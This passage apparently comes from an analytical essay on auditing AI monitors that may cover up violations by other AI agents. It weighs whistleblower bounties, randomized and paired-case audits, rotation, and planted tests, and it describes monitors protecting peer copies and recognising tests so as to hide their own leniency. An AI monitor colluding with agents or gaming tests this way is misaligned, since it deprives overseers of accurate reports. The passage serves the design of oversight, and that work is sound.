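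Whistleblower agents avoid some of these problems because they need not take part in the collusion. One could compare the monitor's decisions with the evidence and earn a bounty for each cover-up that an independent check confirms. But false reports could far outnumber correct ones. Suppose the monitor covers up a violation in 10 of 10,000 cases, and the whistleblower detects 90 percent of these but wrongly reports 1 percent of the other 9,990 cases. It would file about 109 reports, and only 9 would be right. Checking them all could cost more than the cover-ups, and an agent hoping for bounties might make up more.

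Audits can examine a sample of the monitor's decisions, with some chosen at random so that the monitor cannot predict which. An auditor can also give an AI monitor the same case twice, with one detail changed and no memory of the first time, which would be difficult with a person. The detail might be the name of the watched agent's developer or, as in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, the consequence of the verdict. If the verdict changes, something other than the evidence influenced it. This would partly solve the problem of attribution, because a monitor that had merely missed the violation would probably miss it both times.

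Audits fail if the records are false or the agents communicate in ways that the auditor can't recognise. Auditors can also mistake similarity for collusion. Two copies of a model may give the same wrong verdict because their errors are correlated, even if neither is protecting the other.

Regulators use rotation to counter cognitive capture, but it is harder to apply to AI monitors. Replacing one copy of a model with another would achieve little, since both have the same dispositions. Clearing a monitor's memory of past dealings with an agent should help more, because models in the peer-preservation experiments protected cooperative peers most. It would not remove the problem, because they also protected uncooperative peers. An operator could also switch between monitors from different developers, but would have to recalibrate each one. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe to a new task without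 resetting its threshold, its false alarm rate rose from the intended 1 percent to between 2.5 and 4 percent.

None of these tools stops an owner from choosing a lenient threshold. To address this, Idowu and colleagues recommend separating oversight from operation, so that the team responsible for an agent's performance does not decide what counts as collusion or when to impose a sanction. Within one company, though, both teams may still answer to the same executive.

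Planted tests, the staged violations central to Rahman's contract, could reveal whether a monitor covers for agents. Suppose a monitor fails to report 5 percent of the violations by copies of itself. If the operator stages 100 such violations, the chance that the monitor fails to report at least one is over 99 percent. If the monitor recognises half of the tests and reports all of those, the chance is still 92 percent, but the operator will think the problem is half as common as it is. If the monitor recognises every test, adding more won't help. In 2015 Volkswagen's cars defeated emissions tests in this way, and the certification paper warns that pricing agents could do the same.

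The tests should therefore look like ordinary work, and some should call for verdicts whose consequences the monitor might try to avoid. A marketplace that plants its own tests can check whether the monitor does what the marketplace wants, but the marketplace might want it to overlook profitable collusion. A regulator or another outsider would have to plant the tests to detect that.
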